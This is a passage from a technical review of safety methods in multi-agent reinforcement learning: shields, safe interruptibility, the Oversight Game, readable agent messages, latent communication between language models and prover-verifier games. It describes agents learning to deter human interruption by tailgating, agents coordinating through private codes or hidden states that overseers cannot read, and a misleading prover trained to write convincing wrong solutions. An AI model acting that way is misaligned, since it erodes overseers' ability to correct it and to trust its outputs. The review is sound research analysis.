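Shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents still collided occasionally after training. The team shield raised reward on three maps and lowered it by half a point on the fourth, so it had no consistent safety premium. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that unsafe actions can destabilise learning. They also tested larger collision penalties in place of a shield, using a simpler learning method. On two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets, and even large penalties could not guarantee that collisions would stop.

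A premium did appear in one of two tasks with four agents. Across 20,000 training episodes, regional shields cut collisions from 14,419 to zero, but the unshielded agents earned more reward. Each collision deducted only one point, and the unshielded agents averaged about 0.7 collisions per episode, so the harm barely lowered their reward.

### One shield for the team or one for each agent

A team shield has to account for every combination of the agents' actions. With five moves each, two agents have 25 combinations and four agents have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a team shield for more than two agents on their maps. Regional shields take less computation because each one handles only the agents in its area, but agents sometimes have to wait at a border, which can lower their reward.

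Another option is to give each agent its own shield, so that no central component has to approve actions. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can rule out the best safe behaviour. Their example can be pictured as two robots meeting at a doorway, where each can wait or go. Suppose the team gets a reward of 3 if only the first robot goes, 2 if only the second goes and 0 if both wait, and that the robots collide if both go. A team shield blocks only the collision, so the team can still get 3. An individual shield must keep its robot safe whatever the other robot does, so it can never let its robot go. Both robots therefore always wait and get no reward, however long they train.

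Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts. If the second robot's shield guarantees that the second robot will wait, the first robot's shield can let the first one go. Before training, a program searches for sets of such guarantees and keeps the sets whose guarantees it can prove safe together. During training, the system tries different sets and favours those that yield the most reward. An earlier method, from *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), put the agents in order and let each one rely only on guarantees from agents before it. Adalat and colleagues check all the guarantees at once, so agents can rely on each other's.

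In three of the six simulated tasks, no set of ordinary individual shields could enforce the chosen rule. In one of these, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back. Without promises, the runner's shield has to allow for the others walking off, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. In the three tasks where ordinary individual shields worked, contracts raised reward towards the level of a centrally controlled team with a shield. The method can preserve the best safe policy only if the search finds a set of promises that permits it. For a line of cars, the program checked 12,001 sets of promises and certified 22.

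Individual shields restrict agents even more when the agents can see little of their surroundings. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) had two agents move at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, where each agent saw only nearby squares.

| Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which both reached their targets |
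|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| Cautious | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 0% | 92.9% |

The two shields were equally safe, but agents succeeded 18 times as often with the permissive one. The cautious shield often forced agents to stay in place. In a separate test on a smaller grid, agents trained under the cautious shield did only slightly better than agents moving at random under it, because they couldn't learn to use moves that the shield never allowed. When agents could not see their surroundings at all, the permissive shield failed to find a guaranteed safe action in 32.5 percent of runs, and the success rate fell to 29.5 percent.

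### Reweighting actions by their safety

All these shields classify an action as either safe or unsafe. A car with noisy sensors may know only that accelerating is probably dangerous. For such cases, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, proposed a shield that makes risky actions less likely. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s, the shielded probability is

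π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s, a) / P(safe|s),

where P(safe|s, a) is the estimated probability that the action is safe. The denominator is the average safety of the original policy, Σ π(a|s) P(safe|s, a), and makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Actions that are safer than average become more likely and the others less likely.

In the paper's driving example, there is an 80 percent chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90 percent of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose braking is always safe and the car's policy is to accelerate half the time and brake otherwise. The policy's average safety is then 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.14 / 0.64, or about 22 percent, which raises overall safety to 84 percent. The car still accelerates sometimes and can learn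 from the result, but the shield no longer guarantees that each step is safe.

The formula also addresses a fault in how agents learn behind a blocking shield. The shield makes the agent choose again until it picks a safe action, but common training methods then update the original policy as if it had picked that action unaided. Yang and colleagues explain that this mismatch can lead to a poor policy even if the shield is always right. Their method trains the shielded policy directly and adds a penalty for unsafe choices. They prove that it converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect.

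In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) gave shields of this kind to agents in several games. In Stag Hunt, two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but hunting hares is safer for a player that doubts its partner. A grid version adds movement and replaces hares with plants. In Centipede, a pot grows while both players continue, and a player that stops early takes slightly more than half.

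| Game | What the shield encourages | Reward without shield | Reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Always hunt the stag | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Stag Hunt | Hunt the stag 60% of the time | 1.99 | 2.57 |
| Centipede | Keep playing | 42.4 | 100.5 |
| Grid Stag Hunt | Cooperate when both are near a stag | 13.7 | 68.5 |
| Grid Stag Hunt | Cooperate from anywhere | 13.7 | 386.9 |

"Safety" in these games means following a rule for cooperation, and the designers already knew that cooperation earned more reward. The shield in the first row forbids hunting hares, which leaves the agents only one action, so the perfect score reflects the designers' knowledge rather than better learning. A shield that aimed for a 60:40 mix (second row) earned about half as much, so the result depends heavily on the rule. In the grid game, the agents still had to learn how to find and catch stags, and they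 followed either rule about 95 percent of the time.

Centipede shows how a restriction can help exploration. Early in training, one type of unshielded agent chose almost at random, so both players chose to continue only a quarter of the time. Their chance of reaching the fifth stage was 0.25⁴, or 0.4 percent, so they rarely saw the large rewards at the end and learned to take the small one at the start. Shielded agents played to the end from the beginning of training.

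### When one agent's shield changes the others

Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some members of a group. In one game, each of five players either keeps its coins or puts them into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a number that varies around an average, μ, and divides the result equally among the players. If μ is between 1 and 5, then on average each coin contributed makes the group richer but returns only μ/5 of a coin to the contributor. The shielded players always contributed.

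Cooperation and average reward rose with the number of shielded players in this range, partly because the shield forces them to cooperate. Groups in which all the players used the same neural networks provide better evidence that shielded players influence unshielded ones. With the same number of shielded players, these groups cooperated at least as much as groups with separate networks. Training a shielded player changes the network that its unshielded partners also use, so they learn to cooperate too.

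Cooperation spread even when it lowered reward. At μ = 0.5, where the pot loses half its value on average, groups with shared networks cooperated the most, and reward fell as more players had shields. Sharing networks alone did not produce cooperation. In the grid version of Stag Hunt, unshielded teams that shared everything did worst of all, but with five agents, shielding two was enough for such a team to clearly outperform teams that shared less. Shielding part of a group can therefore change how the whole group behaves, for better or worse, depending on the rule the shield enforces.

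A shield can also lower reward when its rule is right on average but has exceptions. In a two-player version of the coin game with μ = 0.5, shielded agents learned to keep their coins and earned slightly less than unshielded agents, which contributed in the occasional rounds with a high multiplier.

### Why interruptions bias learning

A person with a stop button restricts an agent's options only occasionally, but agents can learn to prevent the button's use. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both cars earn reward for speed, and the rear car loses a little reward for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when the other car is close behind, because he fears a crash. The rear car learns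 to tailgate, since this keeps both cars moving fast. Adam is then afraid to brake even on snow, although his brake still works.

Orseau and Armstrong had earlier defined a single agent as safely interruptible if it learns a policy as good as the one it would have learned without interruptions. Teams of agents often don't settle on a best policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues set conditions on the learning process instead. Agents must keep trying every action in every situation, however long training lasts. Given the situation, the action and the agents' current estimates, the next update must also not depend on how often people interrupt.

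To meet the exploration condition, an agent can explore at step t with probability c / log t and obey an interruption with probability 1 − c′ / log t, where c and c′ are constants. Obedience approaches certainty, but slowly. If someone tries to interrupt all m agents at every step, the chance that they are all free and exploring at once is

(cc′ / (log t)²)ᵐ.

These chances add up to infinity over time, so every combination of actions keeps recurring, but very rarely. For two agents with both constants at 1, the chance is about one in 36,000 by the millionth step. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that agents could reduce exploration faster in practice, because nobody would interrupt all of them constantly.

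They also propose a schedule that replaces log t with the m-th root of n, the number of visits to a situation. This appears to be an error, because the chance would then fall as 1/n², which has a finite sum, so some combinations could stop occurring. Using the 2m-th root would fix it.

### A two-action example

Whether agents meet the condition on updates depends on what they record. Independent learners estimate only the value of their own actions, while joint-action learners see every agent's actions and estimate the value of each combination.

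Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. They are independent learners that currently prefer 0. Each explores in 20 percent of rounds by choosing at random, so each plays 0 in 90 percent of rounds. People then start interrupting each agent in half the rounds, with the interruptions to A and B independent of each other. Interrupting A forces it to play 0, and interrupting B forces it to play 1, so B now plays 0 in only 45 percent of rounds.

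| Rounds that A learns from | Average reward for 0 | Average reward for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before interruptions began | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| All rounds with interruptions in use | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Only rounds in which nobody interrupted | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If A learns from every round, it comes to prefer 1. B still prefers 0, because interrupting A keeps it playing 0 in 55 percent of rounds. Each agent has adapted to what people forced the other to do, so when the interruptions stop, the two at first match in only 18 percent of rounds, compared with 82 percent before the interruptions began.

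Joint-action learners avoid this error. They record that the reward is 1 when both agents choose 0, which stays true however often anyone interrupts the agents. But they have to observe every agent's action, and their tables grow quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations per situation, while an independent learner needs only five entries.

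El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy for independent learners is to discard every round in which any agent was interrupted. This restores the correct averages, as the last row shows, but the agents need a signal when an interruption occurs. It also leaves them less experience to learn from. Only a quarter of the rounds remain in the example, and with ten agents and the same rate of interruption, about one in 1,000 would remain, so the premium would be much slower learning. Liu's circuit breaker instead keeps training agents during a freeze, because it uses the intervention as a punishment.

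Discarding rounds can mislead agents if interruptions depend on what happened after they acted. If an operator marked every step that ended in a ditch as an interruption, the agents would never learn that they could reach the ditch. The proof therefore assumes that the decision to interrupt depends only on the situation before the agents act. Even with this assumption, the proof covers individual updates rather than the final result. Interruptions can still push agents into some situations more often than others, which can affect which of several stable outcomes a team reaches.

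### Letting the agent ask for oversight

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let the agent choose when to accept oversight. They leave a finished agent's policy unchanged and train a control layer around it. At each step, the layer either plays, which carries out the agent's proposed action, or asks. At the same time, a human chooses to trust or to oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

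Their main guarantee is that if the AI benefits from switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch does not make the human worse off. The proof assumes a Markov potential game, in which a single function Φ tracks any gain that either player can make by changing its own policy. The expected returns of the AI and the human are then

V(AI) = Φ + U(AI) and V(human) = Φ + U(human),

where U(AI) depends only on the human's policy and U(human) only on the AI's. If the AI gains from playing, Φ must have risen, because the AI cannot change U(AI). The human gains too unless U(human) falls. An "ask-burden" assumption rules this out by requiring that U(human) never falls when the AI stops asking.

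The result depends mostly on these assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their main experiments, but then whatever benefits one obviously benefits the other. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ), which is 400κ at a discount factor of 0.99.

A separate result bounds the agent's loss on its original task. If each correction reduces the expected return by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), or 100ε at the same discount factor of 0.99. The bound does not cover a shutdown that ends a valuable task.

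In the first simulation, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before lava appeared in three places along it. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent with random safe moves. During training, violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, and the rate of intervention fell from about 50 to 28.2 percent. The agent still reached the goal, though the random corrections caused some detours. The original route was faster but ran through all three patches of lava, so the comparison again depends on whether unsafe performance counts.

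The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with software tools, for example to give guests access to a smart lock. Two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, played the AI and the human. On 30 scenarios held back from training, their average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The AI interrupted its work to ask the human at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones.

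The designers attached penalties to the risky steps, and both models learned from them. The experiment therefore shows that two models can coordinate once they have learned from penalties where the danger is. A real overseer would have to recognise danger without such penalties. *The Oversight Game* also warns in its lay summary that people stop giving useful responses if an AI asks too often.

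## Making agents' messages readable

Liu's circuit-breaker experiment had no group with unrestricted messages, so it can't show what agents lose by having to use symbols. Other researchers have compared cooperating agents that send readable messages with agents that are free to use private ones, without punishing either. Readable messages rarely lowered reward and often sped up learning. But the agents that sent them usually got extra help during training, and few of the experiments check whether an outsider would be right to believe the messages.

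### Why agents develop private codes

Researchers call a code that agents develop during training emergent communication. Suppose a speaker sees which of two situations holds, and a listener has to choose the matching action. The speaker can send A or B. It sends A in situation 1, and B in situation 2, with probability ½ + x. The listener answers A with action 1, and B with action 2, with probability ½ + y. They succeed with probability

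½ + 2xy.

Untrained agents start near x = y = 0 and succeed half the time. The speaker's choice of symbols doesn't affect the reward while the listener ignores them, and the listener gains nothing by using symbols sent at random, so the agents can improve only if both happen to change together.

The formula also shows why the codes are private. The agents always succeed at x = y = ½, where A stands for situation 1, and also at x = y = −½, where A stands for situation 2. With ten situations and ten symbols there are 3,628,800 equally good codes, and the reward does not favour one that people would recognise.

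If something outside the game fixes the speaker's code at x = ½, the probability of success becomes ½ + y, and the listener can improve from the first round. A rule that makes messages readable may therefore also make them easier to learn.

### Three ways to make a channel readable

One way to make agents' messages readable is to restrict them to a small set of symbols. Liu's agents use vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. A codebook might have four entries, numbered 1 to 4: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the speaker's network produces (0.9, 0.2), the nearest entry is number 2, so the speaker sends "2" and the listener looks up (1, 0). The speaker also sends "2" if the network produces (0.7, 0.4), so the listener can't tell the two cases apart. Each message carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Losing the extra detail doesn't affect reward if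 the same response suits both cases, but otherwise it lowers reward however well the agents learn.

Symbols also make learning harder. A small change in the speaker's vector usually leaves the symbol the same, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the network. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, updates the network as if the rounding had not happened, which gives only an approximate signal. Agents can instead treat each symbol as an action and learn by trial and error, but *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) says this is inefficient and often leads to worse policies. That paper builds on a method that adds random noise before rounding, so that the channel behaves like a continuous one and training gets an unbiased signal. Better training methods can therefore reduce some of the loss from using symbols. Continuous messages avoid the training problem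 altogether, but *CtD* (2026) notes that they rule out a language made of discrete words.

Some tasks need very little communication capacity. In *RAVEN* (2026), a 2-bit channel raised the success rate in a predator-prey game by 42.8 percentage points with the rest of the learner unchanged. On two standard collections of team tasks, the method scored higher on average than methods that exchange 2,000 to 4,000 bits. A small vocabulary makes messages easy to count, which Liu's monitor requires, but it doesn't make them easy to understand. Agents in *RAVEN* interpret the same symbol differently depending on what they see, so an observer with access only to the symbols could not decode them.

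A second approach adds an objective for informativeness. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) gives developers three weights to set, which amounts to training agents to maximise

λ_U · utility + λ_I · informativeness − λ_C · complexity.

Utility is success at the task. Informativeness is how much a listener could learn from the message about what the speaker saw, whether or not the task requires it. Complexity is how much detail the speaker puts into its messages. Agents trained for utility alone may omit anything the task doesn't reward, which leaves little for an outsider to interpret.

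The third approach trains agents to use human words. In an early example, *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), a speaker had to tell a listener which of two pictures to pick, and was also trained to label pictures with their ordinary names. The agents still reached perfect communication after 15,000 trials, and many of their symbols now matched the labels.

### Describing first, using later

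In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), Lin, Huh and colleagues tested whether making messages informative could help agents start communicating. In their system, one network compresses what an agent sees into a string of symbols, and another tries to reconstruct the view from those symbols. Only the reconstruction error trains the network that produces the messages, while reward trains the agent to use the messages it receives and to act.

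The experiments used three games. In the first, two agents each have to tell the other which of ten kinds of picture they see. In the second, two agents have to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents search a grid for a goal, and fewer steps are better. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| How agents learn their messages | Pictures (reward) | Doors (reward) | Goal (steps) |
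|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| From reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| From reward, with incentives to signal and listen | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| By reconstructing the view | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

Messages learned from reward alone hardly helped. When Lin and colleagues also trained the reconstructive messages on reward, results worsened in the first two games and stayed about the same in the third. They suspect that the added training brought back the problem of speaker and listener having to explore together.

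The comparison doesn't include the best private codes, though. Lin and colleagues studied agents that learn independently, while other methods use the listener's errors to correct the speaker's network directly, which avoids much of the early period when agents fail to communicate. The messages in Lin and colleagues' study are also only partly readable, because two agents may use different symbols for the same thing and an observer would need each agent's own decoder. Lin and colleagues warn that the method may fail where agents have to be selective, since their agents broadcast whatever they see.

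In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) found that human partners learned agents' symbols faster and better when the symbols were based on learned prototypes than when they were "one-hot" symbols, which bear no relation to each other.

*AI Mother Tongue* reports the largest speed-up. Liu trained a shared codebook on images before the agents started to play, and the agents then settled on cooperation in about 200 rounds, compared with about 9,000 for a conventional version. A version with incentives to signal and listen had not settled after more than 10,000 rounds. Liu concludes that agents need a shared set of symbols more than they need such incentives.

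But cooperation was always the best choice in that game, so the agents had nothing to tell each other, and the single message they came to favour carried almost no information. Liu also gave the agents extra training objectives, such as predicting each other's messages, so it is hard to attribute the results to the codebook alone. The agents learned to cooperate quickly, but no group used continuous messages, so the experiment doesn't measure how much performance, if any, is lost by using symbols.

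### Human language against private codes

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, had language models play team games in text and recorded what they wrote to each other. They then trained ordinary learning agents on the same games with the combined loss

L = L(reward) + λ · L(language).

An agent's message is a vector of 256 numbers. The second term shrinks as this vector becomes more similar to the vector for the sentence a language model wrote in the same situation. An observer can translate a message by looking up the recorded sentence whose vector is closest.

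The most useful baseline for the language-aligned agents, called LangGround, is IC3Net, which has a similar architecture but learns its messages from reward alone. After training, the two methods did about equally well in a pursuit game where predators could see the neighbouring squares. LangGround agents finished sooner when predators could see only their own square, and also in a harder search-and-rescue task. Each result comes from three training runs.

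So readability had no measurable premium, but the comparison was uneven because the IC3Net agents had no recorded messages to learn from. Those messages came from competent players and reflected what they were doing, so agents that learned to imitate them also learned something about how to play. Li and colleagues give this as the main reason those agents learned faster.

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of learning a language from the effect of communicating in it. In their main task, four agents hunt two prey on an 18 × 18 grid. A hand-written rule turns what each agent sees into a few words, such as "Prey North East", and the agents learn to produce and understand these descriptions as they learn to hunt. In five tasks with seven runs each, these agents ended ahead of agents with private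 continuous codes on every task and learned faster on three. Their messages averaged 1.19 words.

Toquebiau and colleagues then removed parts of the system in the hunting task:

- Agents that learned the language but couldn't send messages did better than agents that did neither. Some of the benefit therefore came from learning to describe the scene, which sorted the agents' internal representations by where the prey was.
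- When all agents received perfect descriptions from the rule, those that had also trained on the language did better than those that had not.
- Agents that sent their entire observation did worse than any group that sent descriptions. An observation consists of 77 numbers (two coordinates and three colour values for each of 25 squares) and contains everything the description does, but listeners had to work out which numbers mattered.

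The last result suggests that capacity did not limit these teams. Naming an exact square on the grid takes log₂ 324, or about 8.3 bits, while naming one of nine regions takes about 3.2. If the words divide the map into thirds in each direction, "north east" covers 6 × 6 squares, only one square wider and taller than the 5 × 5 area an agent can see. A hunter that heads there will probably find the prey, so the missing five bits make little difference.

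The result was less favourable in a task that needed more precision. Two agents had to stand on landmarks of the same colour. Each landmark was only 2 × 2 squares, and each agent saw only the square it stood on, so a rough direction still left a lot of searching. The language agents learned slowly at first, and agents using a private code nearly matched them by the end.

Somebody has to know in advance what is worth saying, and these scores don't account for that. Toquebiau and colleagues chose a vocabulary for each task that covered what mattered in it. Some of the improvement therefore reflects what the designers already knew, as it did with the shields that forced agents to hunt stags.

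### A direct comparison of message sizes

*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines all three approaches in a system called GLC. Its agents send discrete symbols, which are trained to reconstruct what the agents see and to align with sentences from language models. A further objective trains agents in the same scene to send similar messages. The table gives results for the easier of the two pursuit games that Li and colleagues used, with Lin and colleagues' method listed as "Autoencoded symbols".

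| Method | Aligned with language | Bits per step | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | Yes | 32 | 4.5 |
| LangGround | Yes | 8,192 | 5.3 |
| Autoencoded symbols | No | 24 | 5.4 |
| IC3Net | No | 8,192 | 5.5 |
| No messages | – | 0 | 6.6 |
| VQ-VIB | No | 58 | 7.2 |

GLC teams finished 18 percent sooner than IC3Net teams and used 1/256 as many bits per step. Teams using VQ-VIB, an earlier method that uses vector quantisation and penalises complexity, did worse than teams that sent no messages. The size of VQ-VIB's symbols can't be the reason, since two methods with smaller symbols did well. Its penalty on complexity may have removed useful detail, or the unhelpful messages may have acted as noise while the agents were learning.

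Du, Wu and colleagues also looked for a trade-off within their method. In the harder pursuit game, they compared fixed weights on the objectives with a schedule that started with little weight on reconstruction and slowly raised it. The schedule shortened the average game from 9.62 steps to 8.71. The messages' BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the language models' sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.62, a drop within the reported margin of error. They credit the schedule with a more compressed code, but both versions sent 32 bits per step, so the schedule used fewer bits in total only because games ended sooner.

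### Whether outsiders can use the messages

BLEU and vector similarity measure how closely a message resembles a reference sentence, so a message can score well and still state a wrong fact. Li and colleagues tested agents on prey locations absent from training. In their examples, the translated message for prey at (1, 1) puts the prey at (1, 0), while the message for prey at (1, 3) gives the correct location. Vector similarity was 0.81 for both locations, and BLEU was higher for (1, 1), at 0.41 compared with 0.27 for (1, 3). These are single examples, but they show why an overseer would want to know how often the stated facts are true.

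Readability also depended on how many situations the recorded sentences covered. In the situations they didn't cover, the average similarity was 0.67 with 75 percent coverage and 0.19 with 25 percent. An overseer most needs the messages when something unexpected happens, which is when the agents are least likely to have learned words for it.

A shared language should also help agents work with partners they didn't train with. Toquebiau and colleagues tested this by forming teams of four from agents trained in separate runs. Success dropped clearly for agents with private codes but only moderately for agents that had learned words, which did best in every mixture. Agents whose continuous messages merely resembled language, as in Li and colleagues' method, lost about as much as those with private codes. The agents that had learned words also responded sensibly to messages the researchers inserted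 by hand, and usually became more likely to move north after "prey north".

Li and colleagues put two trained agents in a team with a language model and counted the steps they needed.

| Trained agents' messages | Pursuit, neighbours visible | Pursuit, own square only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with language | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Autoencoded | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| None | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

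With 24 episodes per figure, the first two rows differ by only 1 to 1.5 standard errors, so alignment had no clear effect here. In the two harder tasks, agents seem to do better with either kind of message than with none. The autoencoded agents could still understand each other, which may be why they did well with a partner that couldn't read their messages.

### Language models that stop using words

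Teams of language models start out with readable messages, so the question is how much they would gain by giving up words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one model write a plan and another carry it out. The second model could receive either the text or the first model's hidden states, which are the vectors a model computes just before choosing each token (a word or part of one). By their figures, a hidden state can hold about 40,000 bits, compared with about 15 for a token.

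The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The household tasks took place in a text-based simulation, and those results are for a receiver with 7 billion parameters.

| What the receiver gets | Household, familiar | Household, unfamiliar | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 70.5 | 65.4 | 36.9 |
| Text, after full training on text plans | 67.1 | 64.9 | 38.4 |
| Text, put in place of hidden states | 64.3 | 62.4 | 34.4 |
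| Nothing | 62.1 | 62.2 | 33.3 |

How much performance agents lose by communicating in text rather than hidden states depends on the text baseline. Text scores about 6 points lower on familiar household tasks when it is fed into the system designed for hidden states. With a receiver properly trained on text, the gap is about 3 points on those tasks and half a point on unfamiliar ones, and text leads by 1.5 points on maths problems. The nearly 3,000 times greater capacity of hidden states therefore improved performance very little.

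Even the small gains may not all come from communication. When Du, Wang and colleagues sent random vectors with the same mean and spread as real hidden states, the receiver still completed 64.9 percent of the unfamiliar household tasks, the same share as with text. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tests three such systems for this problem by giving receivers messages from other examples while keeping the reasoning process the same.

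Speed may be a better reason for agents to stop communicating in words. Du, Wang and colleagues compressed the messages to as few as eight vectors, which made communication up to 24 times faster and kept performance competitive. The premium for readable messages is therefore mainly extra computation.

According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), the field has settled on a compromise in which agents use text where people need to oversee the result and hidden states to communicate with each other. This leaves unreadable the exchanges that someone worried about hidden coordination most needs to read. *HyLaT* (2026) combines both formats in one system, sending dense information as hidden states and short, critical signals as text. This saves time, but an overseer can read only what the agents choose to put into text, and the system does not ensure that the text matches the hidden states.

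## Training language models to give answers that can be checked

Language models lose little by sending each other text instead of hidden states, but readable text can still be hard to check. A reader may take minutes to find a wrong step in a page of arithmetic. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. The large model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the answer right, and they called the lost accuracy a legibility tax. A 2026 experiment avoided almost all of this loss by having a second model write the explanation, which takes more computation.

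### The prover-verifier game

The game is a form of multi-agent training with three roles. A helpful prover writes correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, a misleading prover writes wrong solutions that look right, and a verifier scores each solution without access to the correct answer. One large language model plays both provers, with a different instruction for each role. The verifier is a smaller model from the same family, trained with about a thousandth as much computation.

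Kirchner and colleagues want the game to produce two properties. Write h(x) for the helpful prover's solution to problem x, s(x) for a solution by any prover of the same kind, and v for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Then:

- Completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every such prover, if s(x) is wrong then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

A verifier must accept correct solutions as well as reject wrong ones, because one that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game has a stable outcome in which the verifier commits to its rule first and the provers respond as well as they can. If the rule accepted a wrong solution, the misleading prover would submit it, and the verifier would have done better with another rule. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution.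 Trained networks can't, so in practice the aim is a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is hard to fool.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. They train a fresh verifier to score the correct solutions above the wrong ones.
3. They train a fresh copy of the prover against this verifier, in both roles and on different problems.
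4. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection and start the next round.

Each new verifier therefore trains on the tricks that fooled the previous one, so the prover has to find subtler ones. Its wrong solutions changed from obvious nonsense to arguments with a single misplaced step.

When the verifier scores a solution above the average for the same problem and role, the prover's reward is the difference between the two scores if the answer suits its role, and minus that difference if it does not. For any other solution, the prover loses 1 point. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions.

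| Solution | Margin over average score | Reward if helpful | Reward if misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Correct, fairly convincing | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The third row shows how accuracy can suffer. A helpful prover that finds the right answer by a route the verifier can't follow loses as much as one that writes nonsense. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because it worked better in training. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the two provers adopted different styles, so a verifier could tell them apart by style alone, without learning to check the mathematics.

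The size of the verifier also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable and the provers were weak. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people found the solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a misleading prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

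### The measured legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether text that a small model can check is also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They left out four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each model, so nobody could do well by approving everything.

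The model trained only for correctness produced the solutions that were hardest to check. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones. By the end of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and its accuracy had improved half as much as it would have with training for correctness alone.

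Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them. Kim and Lee, whose own experiment is described below, put them at about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the correctness-only model. If the helpful prover made half the correctness-only model's improvement, the starting model solved about 40 percent of the problems. On Kim and Lee's figures, the legibility tax is about 20 percentage points, or a quarter of what the correctness-only model could solve.

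The human test supports the gain in legibility, but the 45-second limit may account for some of the extra errors. The correctness-only model had learned to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions long, so people may not have had time to finish reading them. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the solutions also became largely unintelligible late in training.

How much of the 20 points was unavoidable is harder to say, because several features of the training could have lowered accuracy without making anything easier to check:

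- The helpful prover shared its network with the misleading one, and its accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues name the sharing as a possible cause.
- They stopped each round once the misleading prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, while the correctness-only model trained for a fixed number of steps. The two models may have had quite different amounts of practice.
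- The prover had to find the answer and present it in the same text. People usually do rough work first and write the proof afterwards.

Kirchner and colleagues point to the last of these when they say their estimate of the trade-off may be "overly pessimistic". They suggest training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its working into a proof.

### Separate models for solving and explaining

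Kim and Lee (2026) carried out this suggestion in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then froze it. A second model, the translator, turns the problem and the solver's working into a proof. The translator plays both roles in the game. In the faithful role it must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier, and in the misleading role it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

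This changes what completeness requires. Under the original definition, a prover fails if it gets one hard problem wrong, even if its other proofs are clear. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accepts the translator's proof whenever the solver's answer is right. They prove that the stable outcomes of their game are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answers and writes proofs that can be checked.

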